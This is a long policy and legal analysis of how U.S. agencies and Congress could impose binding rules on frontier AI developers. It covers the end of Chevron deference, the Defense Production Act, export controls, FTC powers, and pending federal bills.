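# Agency Rulemaking or Legislation as the Basis for Binding AI Rules, and How Each Holds Up in Court

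## How binding federal rules are made and how courts review them

In the United States, Congress can create a binding rule for advanced AI by passing a statute that states the duty itself, or a federal agency can write the duty into a regulation using power that a statute has already given it. The choice matters most for frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability, built by companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some people want agencies to start now under existing laws, while others think only a new statute would hold up in court. Much of the disagreement is about whether judges would read an old statute to cover a new technology, and what they would do to a rule that costs an industry billions of dollars. Predicting this requires an understanding of administrative law, which governs how agencies make rules and how courts review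 them.

### Two routes to a binding duty

For example, Congress could write an act requiring a company to test, before releasing a frontier model, whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon. The act could also define "frontier model" and set a start date and a fine. Once both chambers had passed the act and the President had signed it, the duty would bind every company whose model met the definition.

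Congress could also pass a much shorter law directing the Commerce Department to set testing requirements for frontier models, leaving the department to decide which models to test, which tests to use and how often to run them. This grant of power is called a delegation. If the department followed the required procedures, its rule would bind companies as firmly as a statute. An agency in that position "stands in the place of Congress and makes law", according to a 1987 appeals court decision quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026). Without a delegation, the department could not issue a binding rule, because federal agencies have no inherent power to constrain private conduct, as Adler stresses in *The Delegation Doctrine*.

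Congress delegates mostly because agencies know more and can settle details. In *Regulatory Approaches to AI Liability*, Sharma and Rozenshtein (2024) argue that delegation suits AI in particular because agencies can revise their own rules as the technology changes and can act on a risk before it causes the injury that a private lawsuit requires. They also concede that the government struggles to match what AI companies pay the same experts. The usual objection to delegation is that the officials who write rules answer to voters only indirectly and may depart from what Congress intended. Congress can reduce that risk by giving precise instructions, which leave the agency less discretion.

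Many laws combine the two routes. The Magnuson-Stevens Act, which governs sea fishing, requires foreign vessels in American waters to carry observers and caps observer fees for certain domestic fleets at two or three percent of the value of the catch. It leaves much else to regional fishery plans, which the National Marine Fisheries Service approves and issues as regulations. The act did not specify whether those plans could make Atlantic herring boats pay for their own observers. That dispute reached the Supreme Court, whose decision changed the legal position of every agency, including any that might regulate AI.

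### From delegation to lawsuit

If Congress had given the Commerce Department that power over testing, the department would draft a proposal and send it to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a unit of the White House budget office, because a rule of this size would almost certainly count as "significant". OIRA has reviewed most agencies' rules since President Reagan ordered it in 1981, and a 1993 order from President Clinton still sets the terms. For a rule with large economic effects, the agency must also show that the benefits justify the costs. OIRA checks that analysis, circulates the draft to other agencies, and makes sure that the rule fits the President's policy. Presidents also add their own conditions. Under President Trump's "ten-for-one" rule, an agency that wants one new regulation has to find ten old ones to drop. A rule that the White House dislikes is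 unlikely to be published.

Congress gave some agencies, including the Federal Trade Commission, a degree of independence from the President, mainly by limiting his power to fire their heads. Totenberg (2026) reported in *Supreme Court takes sledgehammer to much of federal government's regulatory structure* that in June the Supreme Court struck down most of the limits protecting that independence.

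The proposal next appears in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette, with a reference to the legal authority behind it. Anyone may comment, and agencies typically allow at least 30 days. The department must review the comments and may change the proposal. After another round at OIRA, it publishes the final rule with a statement of the rule's basis and purpose and its answers to the comments. The rule normally takes effect at least 30 days later. This procedure is called notice and comment. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 statute that sets the default procedure for agencies, requires it for amending or repealing a rule as well as for making one, so a new administration cannot simply delete a rule it has inherited.

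An agency must submit its finished rule to Congress, which can overturn it by a joint resolution under fast-track procedures. Congress can also deny the agency funding to write or enforce the rule.

The APA exempts rules involving military or foreign affairs functions or government contracts from its comment requirement. It also lets an agency go straight to a final rule where comment would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". These exemptions could matter a good deal for AI rules, because AI policy often involves national security and procurement.

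The Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025) sets out the conditions for challenging a rule in court. The agency's decision must be final and have legal consequences. The plaintiff must have a concrete injury that a court can remedy, which a company facing new costs and fines can usually show. The default deadline for suing is six years, but in 2024 the Supreme Court held in *Corner Post* that this period starts only when the rule injures the particular plaintiff. A company founded a decade after a rule was issued can therefore still challenge it, unless Congress has set a different deadline in the statute, as it often does.

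### Orders, guidance and promises

Agencies also issue orders that bind particular companies, such as an order denying a license or imposing a sanction. Several other instruments sound as official but have much less legal effect.

An executive order is the President's instruction to the executive branch. The President can order the Commerce Department to use a power it already has, but he generally cannot give it power over private companies that no statute grants. The APA does not count the President as an agency, so a company that objects to an order usually waits for an agency to carry it out and then sues over the agency's action. *An Overlooked Footnote in Trump v. CASA* (2026) notes that such action is presumptively open to judicial review. The next President can cancel the order by signing another one.

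Guidance is an agency's published view of what the law means or how it plans to use its discretion. Agencies can issue it quickly because it needs no comment period. It does not bind the public, so challengers often cannot get a court to review it. Technical standards have a similar effect. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, publishes standards and guidelines for AI but cannot make or enforce binding rules. Sharma and Rozenshtein classify this work as "soft" law and observe that companies often adopt it anyway.

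Voluntary commitments are weaker still, because a company can abandon them without breaking any AI law. It does run some risk, since the Federal Trade Commission polices deceptive business practices and a broken public promise can count as one. Brookings' *The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine and AI regulation* (2023) discusses the commitments that the White House negotiated with major AI companies that year. It proposes strengthening them by having governments at every level buy AI only from companies that keep them.

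### The four grounds of challenge

A challenger can argue that no statute authorizes what the agency did, that the agency skipped a required procedure, that it reasoned badly, or that it violated the Constitution. These grounds apply to orders as well as rules, and one 2026 dispute raised all four. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to let the Department of War (formerly the Defense Department) use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The department designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes and barred contractors from using its products in department work, and Anthropic sued in two courts.

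The two courts reached opposite results on authority, though the company and its conduct were the same in both cases. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) attributes the difference to the wording of the statutes. The statute before the federal district court in northern California defines a supply chain risk by reference to sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and in August the court held that a company enforcing its contract terms in good faith does not fit that definition. The statute before the appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refers to "any person" who may "manipulate" a product. In September that court held, by two votes to one, that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, regardless of motive.

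For forty years, agencies had an advantage in disputes over what a statute meant. Under *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision about air pollution, a judge first asked whether Congress had directly addressed the precise question. If it had, the judge followed what Congress had said. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge had to accept any permissible reading the agency offered, even if the judge would have read the statute differently.

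The Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). The case concerned a fisheries service rule that made herring boat owners pay for approved observers, at up to $710 a day. The service estimated that this could cut the owners' annual returns by as much as a fifth. Two appeals courts upheld the rule, and the D.C. Circuit did so expressly because the statute was ambiguous and the service's reading was reasonable. The Supreme Court took the cases only to decide whether to overrule *Chevron*. It held that courts must use their own judgment about what a statute means and may not defer to an agency merely because the text is ambiguous. The majority reasoned that the APA directs courts to "decide all relevant questions of law", and that a gap in a statute is poor evidence that Congress wanted the agency to fill it, since Congress may simply not have thought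 of the question. The government argued that agencies know their subject better, but the majority answered that judges can consider that expertise and find it persuasive without being bound by it.

Courts still review agencies' findings of fact and policy choices with some deference. More important for anyone drafting an AI bill, the Court accepted that Congress may openly give an agency discretion by authorizing it to define a term or fill in the details of a scheme, or by using words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". The judge then decides the limits of the delegation and checks that the agency reasoned sensibly within them.

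Sharma and Rozenshtein warned that the end of deference could severely restrict what agencies can do to regulate AI. The law firm McCarter & English thought that the decision does little to hinder AI safety rules as long as Congress is explicit about the powers it gives agencies. Both could be right, because the warning applies to an agency relying on an old statute, while the law firm's view depends on Congress passing a new one.

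Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide a matter of vast economic or political significance.

Procedure is the simplest ground for challenging an agency's action. If an agency announced mandatory model tests in a guidance document and began fining companies that ignored it, a court would very likely throw out the fines because the public had no chance to comment. In the Anthropic dispute, the procurement statute required the missing steps. Chambers' *The Department's War with Anthropic* reports that Judge Rita Lin, who temporarily blocked the department in March 2026, found that it had not followed the safeguards Congress enacted.

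Courts call a badly reasoned rule "arbitrary and capricious". The agency must look at the relevant evidence and draw a rational connection between what it found and what it chose. It loses if it ignored an important part of the problem or gave an explanation that runs against the evidence, and its lawyers cannot supply better reasons later. For example, an agency would risk losing if it required testing only above a certain amount of training compute and never answered comments showing that smaller models had the same dangerous abilities. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court suspended an air pollution rule largely because the Environmental Protection Agency had probably failed to respond adequately to one concern raised in comments. However, the Congressional Research Service notes that courts are sometimes especially deferential to technical predictions, and an AI rule would contain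 many of them.

Lin described the treatment of Anthropic as "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", meaning that the government had punished the company for its speech. Challengers can also argue that the statute behind a rule is unconstitutional. The nondelegation doctrine limits how much lawmaking power Congress may give an agency, but courts currently require only an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, and Adler observes that all but the most open-ended statutes pass.

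Only the constitutional ground applies to an act of Congress. Congress doesn't have to hold a comment period, and courts don't strike down statutes for thin reasoning. A company challenging a rule can use all four arguments and can also challenge the statute behind the rule.

### Stay and vacatur

Lawsuits over rules can take years, so challengers often ask at the start for a stay, an order that suspends the rule in the meantime. Under 5 U.S.C. § 705, a court may postpone a rule's effective date as much as necessary to prevent irreparable injury. The agency may also postpone the date, so a new administration can delay a rule it would rather not defend.

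If the challenger wins outright, the usual remedy is vacatur, which cancels the rule so that the agency can no longer enforce it against anyone, including companies that never sued. An injunction instead orders particular parties to do or stop doing something, and the plaintiff has to prove more to get one. Courts sometimes send a defective rule back to the agency but leave it in force while the agency fixes it. The Congressional Research Service's *"Set Aside" and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act* (2025) estimates that federal courts have probably vacated tens of thousands of agency actions since 1946.

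Vacatur may not last in this form. The APA tells courts to "set aside" unlawful agency action, and the Justice Department has argued since 2018 that this means disregarding the rule in the case at hand and granting relief only to the plaintiff. The argument became stronger in 2025, when the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. CASA* that injunctions protecting everyone in the country probably exceed the courts' powers. According to WilmerHale's *Universal Vacatur Returns To The Supreme Court. Why Regulated Businesses Should Care* (2026), the government asked the Court in October 2026 to end universal vacatur, or at least to require plaintiffs to justify it. Justices Gorsuch, Thomas and Barrett have been sympathetic to that view, while Justice Kavanaugh has defended the existing practice.

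If the government won, a testing rule for frontier models could bind some developers and not others. There are so few of these companies, most of them rich, that each could file its own suit, so the change would probably protect an AI rule less than it would protect a rule covering thousands of small firms.

### The position in December 2026

Congress has passed no statute on frontier AI. Several bills are pending, and a few states, including California and New York, have enacted their own laws for frontier developers. The federal government has so far acted through executive orders, voluntary agreements with the companies, and agency orders, including a June 2026 export order, under statutes that Congress wrote for other purposes.

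## The case for regulating AI under statutes that already exist

Supporters of regulating AI under older statutes start from Congress's inaction. Dobbs-Allsopp, Shaw and colleagues surveyed what federal agencies could already do about AI in *Taking Further Agency Action on AI* (2024), written for two left-leaning policy groups, the Center for American Progress and Governing for Impact. They complained that Congress had taken almost no meaningful action on technology in thirty years, apart from banning a single app. On AI, the Senate had held closed-door forums and published a white paper, and the House had only just set up a task force. Dobbs-Allsopp and colleagues expected no comprehensive AI law from that Congress, and it passed none.

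Many federal statutes regulate an activity whatever tool a company uses for it, so agencies already have a great deal of power over AI. A lender that turns people down because of their race breaks the law whether a loan officer or a model made the decision. Lina Khan, who then chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said, "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books." Four agencies took that position jointly in April 2023, and ten did a year later. A bipartisan group of senators agreed that consumer protection and civil rights laws should apply to the companies that build AI as well as to those that use it.

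Agencies can also move fast. Some of the best evidence comes from *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 memo by the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group. On August 26, 2022, the Commerce Department sent Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, a letter that immediately required it to get a license to sell certain chips to China and Russia. A broader rule followed in October. Nvidia altered its chips to avoid the limits, and a year later Commerce issued a new rule that covered the altered chips and took effect within days. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, said that if companies redesigned a chip to get around the line, "I'm going to control it the very next day." Congress could hardly have passed statutes fast enough to keep up with Nvidia's changes.

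Few people who hold this view think new legislation is unnecessary. Dobbs-Allsopp and colleagues call it vital and present agency action as what the government can do until it comes. They say they did not analyze the litigation risk of their proposals, and they were writing just before the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference. Their survey therefore lists possible sources of agency authority, some of which a court could still reject.

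### Rules for AI in one sector

The survey contains more than 80 recommendations for the White House budget office, the Labor and Education departments, and the agencies that regulate housing and finance. Agencies often have clear authority in these areas. Lenders use AI to decide who gets a loan and landlords use it to screen tenants, and regulators have policed both decisions for decades. An agency that writes a rule about such a system is regulating a company it already supervises, for a harm Congress has already named. The FTC has brought some cases without needing a new rule. In August 2023 it sued a company called Automators for deceiving customers with exaggerated claims about its AI tools, as it would have for exaggerated claims about anything else.

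Agencies still have to work out which powers over AI existing statutes give them, and they have been slow to start. In 2020 the Office of Management and Budget told them to list those powers, and the Department of Health and Human Services appears to have been the only one to answer in detail.

In its March 2026 framework, the Trump administration also prefers existing sector agencies to a new regulator. The 2024 survey was written in the hope that those agencies would issue many new rules, but relying on them also suits an administration that wants few rules of any kind.

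A sector agency has authority over a model only when somebody uses it in that sector. A banking regulator can tell a bank how to check an AI system before relying on it, but it has no obvious authority over a company training a general-purpose model that might help someone build a biological weapon. That risk arises before any bank, landlord or hospital uses the model. An agency that wants to regulate the training or release of frontier models has to find a statute that covers developers directly, and no existing statute was written for that purpose.

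LawAI examined whether existing statutes could support a full oversight regime, in which the government would track and license advanced chips, track and license the training of frontier models, and license their release. Its short answer is "no", and it adds that a robust regime "would almost certainly require new legislation". Most of the memo covers the parts of such a regime that agencies might be able to carry out under existing law. It ranks the available powers by their likely usefulness, with the Defense Production Act, export controls, emergency economic powers, conditions on federal money and the FTC's consumer protection powers at the top. It doesn't estimate which would survive a lawsuit, because that would depend on how the agency used them.

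### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the President could direct industry toward military needs. Title I lets the President allocate materials and facilities, and make companies accept government contracts and put them ahead of other work. Title III provides loans, purchases and subsidies. Title VII contains definitions and various other powers, including section 705, which lets the government collect information from companies.

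Actions under the act must serve "national defense". According to *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025), the term originally covered military and atomic energy operations, and Congress later added energy production, emergency preparedness and, after the September 11 attacks, the protection of critical infrastructure. This last addition gives an AI regulator its best argument, since a model that can break into power grids or banking networks is clearly relevant to protecting them.

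Section 705 of the DPA could support a duty to report. It lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", so Commerce, which exercises the power for him, does not always have to write a rule first. But the information must be necessary or appropriate for enforcing or administering the DPA, or for studies of what American industry can produce. A developer could argue that Commerce was collecting its test results to regulate AI, and that no DPA program needed them. Section 705 also covers only the collection of information, so Commerce would need another power to stop a company from releasing a model that failed a safety test. The maximum fine for refusing to answer is $10,000, a trivial amount for a frontier developer.

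The strongest powers in the Defense Production Act are in Title I. LawAI suggests that Commerce could in theory allocate scarce AI chips only to companies that met its licensing requirements, or order other companies to put different work ahead of dangerous models, but considers this unlikely. No administration has used the allocation power since the Cold War. Using Title I to hold back a product would also be new, since agencies used it during the pandemic to speed up production of masks, ventilators and vaccines.

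In 2026 the government threatened to use the DPA, probably Title I, for something close to the opposite purpose. Before the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, it warned that it might invoke the act to obtain Claude on its own terms. AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) quotes Joel Dodge, an industrial policy lawyer at Vanderbilt, who said that the government had never used the act to make a company produce something the company considered unsafe, or to dictate its terms of service. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the Defense Production Act* (2026) reprints part of an analysis by Alan Rozenshtein, who noted that President Biden's earlier use of the act made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the DPA does not reach AI at all. Rozenshtein added that this would not make every demand lawful. But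 anyone who favors a broad reading of the DPA to get safety reports should expect a later administration to rely on the same reading when it wants safeguards removed.

### The 2023 order and the reporting rule

President Biden's use of the Defense Production Act is the main attempt so far to impose duties on frontier developers under an old statute. Executive Order 14110, which he signed in October 2023, told the Commerce Department to require reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", roughly what people now call a frontier model. Until Commerce set its own definition, the order covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, more than any model known at the time had used.

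The companies had an ongoing duty to report on their training runs and how they secured them. The reports also had to cover who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), how the companies protected the weights, and how the model had performed in red-teaming, where testers try to get it to do dangerous things.

Commerce began to require reports within three months. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) covered the start of the program in January 2024, when the administration was also considering legislation. At that stage, Commerce published no rule and few details of what it was asking for.

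Republican officials, libertarian commentators and some industry lobbyists said that the order was illegal, often arguing that the DPA is about production, not restriction. LawAI thought that argument legally dubious. It seems weak, since section 705 concerns information and the order's reporting requirements did too. Mehra argues more carefully, from the statute's purpose, that the order tied those requirements to goals such as labeling AI-generated content and reducing discrimination and worker displacement, which have little to do with supplying the country's defense. She also objects that the order treated AI as a speculative future threat.

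The point about purpose is good, and an order confined to cyberattacks and weapons would have been easier to defend. The point about speculation is weaker now than when it was made. By the spring of 2026 Anthropic had held its Mythos model back from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier 2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute finding that Mythos could, with some reliability, carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take people 20 hours.

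LawAI's own concern was that permanent reporting under section 705 had little precedent. Commerce had mostly used the section for one-time surveys of an industry, and had last surveyed the AI sector in 1994. In 1992, the first President Bush said that using the section to gather industrial data in peacetime would intrude on American businesses. His remark doesn't bind courts, but it suggests how far the 2023 order went beyond past practice.

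In September 2024 Commerce proposed a rule under the DPA to give the reports a firmer basis. The rule would have required companies to report every quarter on training runs above the threshold and on very large computing clusters. Commerce had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the new administration had no rule to repeal. Nobody had sued over the reports by the time LawAI wrote, and no court settled whether section 705 covers frontier models.

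In spring 2026 the Trump administration was weighing its own review system, under which developers would give the government access to new models before anyone else. Ball and Frazier concluded that the President probably could not compel this under the DPA. They describe Title VII as a "potpourri" of provisions that help administer the act, and regard its information power as a way to find weak points in supply chains. Their objection is stronger against a demand for the model itself than against a demand for test results. Companies have answered government questionnaires under section 705 for decades, but handing over a product for inspection before its release looks much more like licensing.

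### Whether the act is still in force

The DPA has always had an expiry date, and Congress has renewed it at least 53 times. It lapsed for part of October and November 2025. Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) records a later extension to September 30, 2026. The stopgap spending text in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moves the date to December 11, 2026, and The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) lists defense production among the authorities that the signed law extended. In October the administration invoked the act to increase fuel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026).

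The Defense Production Act is in force in early December 2026, but most of it will expire within days unless Congress extends it again. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists the few permanent sections. Section 705 is not among them, so a reporting rule that relied on it could lose its legal basis because of a budget dispute.

Section 708 is permanent. It lets the President approve voluntary agreements among companies and protects them from antitrust suits over what they do under those agreements. The agreements cannot bind a company that declines to join. LawAI thinks AI developers could use the section to share information about dangerous capabilities, adopt common safety standards or even agree on how fast training runs grow. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* describes a presidential memo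 that invoked the section for munitions.

A House bill would renew the rest of the act until 2031. The committee approved it 41 to 0 in April, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The bill would raise the fine for withholding information to $100,000 and create a subcommittee on emerging technology that would consider AI. It would also limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies, so a President would have to declare an emergency before allocating chips.

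### Export controls and emergency powers

Commerce's export regulations, issued under the 2018 Export Control Reform Act, require a license to send listed goods, software and technical data abroad. The list has more than 3,000 entries, and "export" includes showing a controlled item to a foreign national inside the United States. Commerce could in theory list the weights of dangerous models and license only developers that had tested them. Because frontier developers hire and sell worldwide, such a license would affect much of their ordinary business. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule required licenses for some weights, but the next administration dropped it. Commerce applied its export powers to AI models in June 2026.

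The regulations generally exempt anything already published without restriction. A company that puts its weights online for everyone to download may therefore escape a control that would apply if it sent them to one foreign customer. That is an odd result for a policy meant to keep dangerous models from adversaries.

Closing that gap would raise a First Amendment problem, because in the 1990s courts struck down export rules that stopped people from publishing encryption software. LawAI thinks the government would have a better case with model weights, since they tell a computer what to do and no human can read them. It also points to a separate rule requiring Americans to get a license before supporting certain foreign weapons programs. Giving a weapons program access to a model might count as support, and a ban on that would restrict conduct without directly restricting publication.

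The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the President "investigate, regulate, or prohibit" transactions involving a foreign country or national, once he has declared an emergency over a largely foreign threat. Biden's 2023 order also used it. In January 2024 Commerce proposed that American cloud providers verify their foreign customers and report any that might be training a powerful model for cyberattacks, which drew much less controversy than the DPA reports. LawAI suggests that the same power might support a requirement that American developers evaluate their models before selling subscriptions abroad, though the act exempts "information" and "informational materials" and nobody knows whether model weights would count. The act is a weak basis for general AI rules mainly because it requires a foreign connection. Ball and Frazier dismiss it as authority for reviewing American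 companies' models, and courts would probably agree if a rule covered purely domestic releases.

### Federal money and consumer protection

The government can also set conditions for the companies it buys from. The Procurement Act lets the President set policy for federal contracts, and courts generally accept a condition that has a reasonably close connection to economical and efficient purchasing. LawAI expects that an order putting safety terms in all federal AI contracts would survive this lenient test. These terms could require outside audits or bar contractors from releasing any large model that an expert has not certified. They could also bar contractors from dealing with companies that reject the same terms, a condition LawAI calls novel and aggressive but likely to hold up in court.

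Of these powers, attaching conditions to federal money is probably the firmest legal basis for a release condition, but a company can avoid the duty by giving up the money. The government also decides what it wants as a customer. In January 2026 the Defense Secretary told his department to put "any lawful use" language in all its AI contracts within 180 days, which conflicted directly with Anthropic's terms. Grant conditions are harder for a President to impose alone, because the power to attach them comes from Congress.

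Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The FTC has used this text to build a body of data security requirements. It sued companies for careless handling of personal data, and the great majority settled, agreeing to specified security practices and outside audits. In several cases, a company had to delete models developed from illegally collected data. The FTC could try the same approach with frontier developers, arguing that it is unfair to release a model without reasonable safety testing. Section 6(b) also lets it demand confidential business information for industry studies without alleging wrongdoing, so it could gather facts about training without using the DPA.

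This would be slow and uneven, because a settlement binds only the company that signs it. A developer with enough money to fight could also make the FTC prove that a poorly tested model was likely to injure consumers, a standard that fits awkwardly with the risk that a terrorist uses the model to make a weapon. LawAI saw little sign that the commission wanted to take this on.

The legal theories for powers ranked below these five are strained. The Atomic Energy Act restricts data on the design of nuclear weapons, so the Energy Department might claim that a capable enough model needs a permit because it could produce such data. The law against biological weapons forbids "knowingly" helping a foreign state or organization develop them. To apply it, a court would have to accept that a developer did so by releasing a general-purpose model. The Communications Act allows the President in an emergency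 to shut down certain devices that emit radio waves and could serve as navigational aids. That might describe most of the computers in a data center, but no President has ever used the power.

Ball and Frazier propose replacing mandatory review of models with voluntary testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that leading developers already let examine their models. A company might well prefer two or three weeks of testing to being blamed for a cyberattack it could have prevented. By October 2026, the administration's system had become firmer than voluntary testing, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described it as de facto licensing. The administration had not published the framework behind the system, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. Notice-and-comment rulemaking would have required the government to state publicly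 which models were covered and what legal authority it was relying on.

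## The case for new legislation, and the dispute over how much it should delegate

The secrecy of the administration's review system has led people with opposite views of AI risk to ask Congress for a statute. Bullock (2026), who studies catastrophic AI risks at LawAI, argues for stronger federal oversight of frontier developers in *Congress Should Do Something*. Londoño (2026) opposes any requirement that the government approve AI models before release, but also wants Congress to legislate, in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute.

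Both respond to a June 2026 order in which the Commerce Department used its export powers to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5, a new Anthropic model. Anthropic found it could comply only by switching the model off for everyone. Fable returned weeks later with tighter guardrails, after private talks between the company and the White House. According to Londoño, Anthropic said that officials had helped test the model and assured the company it was safe, and the government then justified the order with verbal evidence. The public learned of the model's alleged flaw from the press.

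### What a statute would add

Londoño complains that nobody knows what made these models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. He dislikes the way the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines and opposes an "FDA for AI", but he thinks the White House system may be worse. The FDA has to give technical reasons tied to particular risks, companies can contest them, and Congress has set out what the agency may do. The White House system offers almost none of this. Bullock objects to the June order even on the assumption that Fable was dangerous. He writes that the government had to scramble, used powers that were not designed for frontier AI, and gave the company no due process. Because the APA exempts military and foreign affairs functions, a new statute would probably need its own procedures.

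A statute could also settle which agency may regulate frontier models and how far its authority extends. Amon (2024), in *The End of Chevron Deference Risks Stifling AI Regulation*, expects courts after *Loper Bright* to define terms such as "foundation models" when Congress leaves them vague. Congress can avoid that by stating exactly which decisions it is delegating to an agency, though Amon doubts that it has the expertise to do this well. In a 2024 survey, only 7 percent of senior congressional staff were fully satisfied with the time and resources Congress had to understand policy. Amon suggests reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science until it lost its funding in 1995.

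Kelsey Quinn is more pessimistic in New Lines Institute's *How the U.S. Should Regulate AI After the End of Chevron Deference*. She predicts that judges with no grounding in AI will decide whether each technical rule is persuasive. That goes too far, because courts still show agencies deference on facts and policy. But *Loper Bright* allows her remedy, an AI agency with explicit authority and some room to adapt.

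The argument from democratic consent is that elected legislators should decide how much risk the public has to bear. Hadfield (2026), a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, observes in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that AI companies and industry-led standards bodies now largely decide this, with little government input. Bullock expects that without a statute, the executive branch and the intelligence agencies will take over case by case, which he considers less legitimate and less effective than a law.

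Limiting the President through legislation is harder. Londoño argues that an administration can punish an AI company whenever it has a usable tool, such as an export control or a supply chain designation. A statute that only created a new review process would add another such tool. To constrain the President, Congress would have to make the new process exclusive or narrow the older powers, and neither Londoño nor Bullock proposes wording for that.

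Bullock's most practical argument is about expertise. If AI soon poses severe national security risks, the federal government will have to do the serious regulating, because no state has comparable staff, money or authority. An agency can't build technical skill in a few months, so he wants Congress to start before an emergency. This argument would hold even if the first rules achieved little.

### The Great American AI Act draft

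Bullock's model for a statute with broad delegation is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) released in June 2026. Trahan has since put forward the FRONTIER Act, one of several pending bills.

The draft itself would impose some duties. A large developer would have to publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, publish a report on each new model, and report serious incidents. Every six months an outside auditor would check the developer's compliance and judge whether its precautions were adequate. The draft would also authorize $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and turn it into something close to a regulator.

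Agencies would fill in the rest. The Commerce Department could set the "form, manner, and minimum quality" of the published documents. The center would license auditors, revoke licenses, police conflicts of interest and set minimum requirements for audits. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* adds that Commerce could define when a change to a model is substantial enough to require a new report. Bullock values these powers more than almost anything else in the draft, because tests and safety practices change quickly and Commerce has decades of experience writing complicated rules, which no state agency can match.

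Bullock still thinks Congress should reject the draft as written, because for three years it would displace any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. He would accept trading only the state frontier laws for the federal system, but the draft could displace more. Its definition of development includes training, fine-tuning and testing before release, and no existing preemption statute uses the words "specifically regulating". Bullock expects courts to look at what a state law does in practice, as the Supreme Court did when it blocked a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses. On that reading, the draft would also displace a Texas ban on developing AI intended to produce child sexual abuse material, and might displace several states' child safety rules for chatbots. He worries most about losing laws that states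 would otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029, as the risks become harder to deny.

His analysis also suggests that a statute may not bring certainty. Lawsuits over the meaning of two new words in an act of Congress could last years, much like lawsuits over a vague agency rule.

### Duties fixed by the legislature

Other supporters of legislation want the statute to state the duties and leave agencies little to decide. A company can then read its obligations in one place, and an agency head who dislikes them cannot rewrite them. A challenger also loses most of the arguments available against an agency rule. However, the legislature must vote again to make any correction.

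Londoño leans this way. He wants "a clear set of parameters" confined to significant risks, with firm limits on the regulators. He rejects pre-approval whether Congress or the White House designs it, because he expects it to produce regulatory capture (control of a regulator by the industry it regulates), political favoritism and legal uncertainty. He argues that the FDA can add reviews to a drug for political reasons, and that regulators would be more tempted to do this with products that generate speech. These are good reasons not to let an agency decide which models reach the public. They are weaker against the kind of delegation in the Great American AI Act draft, because an agency that can reject a careless safety document cannot necessarily block the model that document describes.

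Legislatures have mostly chosen short lists of duties. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compares six state bills with international and company frameworks and finds that the strictest bills failed while modest ones, close to what developers already did, became law. California's governor vetoed the strictest, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York repeats that requirement. Legislators also removed mandatory outside evaluation from the bills that became California's and New York's current laws. These short lists may therefore reflect what the industry would tolerate at the time rather than what legislators thought safe.

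### Licensed private verifiers

Hadfield thinks that neither a legislature nor an ordinary agency can write good technical rules for frontier AI yet. Companies hold most of the knowledge, and researchers have no settled science for measuring a model's risks. A drug company, by contrast, knows which dangers to look for and how to run a clinical trial. The Biden order required developers to report red-teaming results without specifying any tests, and the European Union's AI Act leaves much of its detail to private standards bodies.

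She and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose what they call regulatory markets. The government would set an outcome, such as that a model must not make it easier for a terrorist group to build a biological weapon than existing tools do. It would then license several competing private regulators to turn the outcome into tests and working practices. Every developer would have to hire one and stay in good standing with it. The government would check whether the private regulators were achieving the outcome, and suspend or cancel the license of any that failed.

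The nearest existing model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission that writes rules for securities brokers and can fine or expel them. It has no competitors, but Hadfield wants several private regulators. That would let the government close one without leaving the industry unregulated, and competition should attract investment in better tests.

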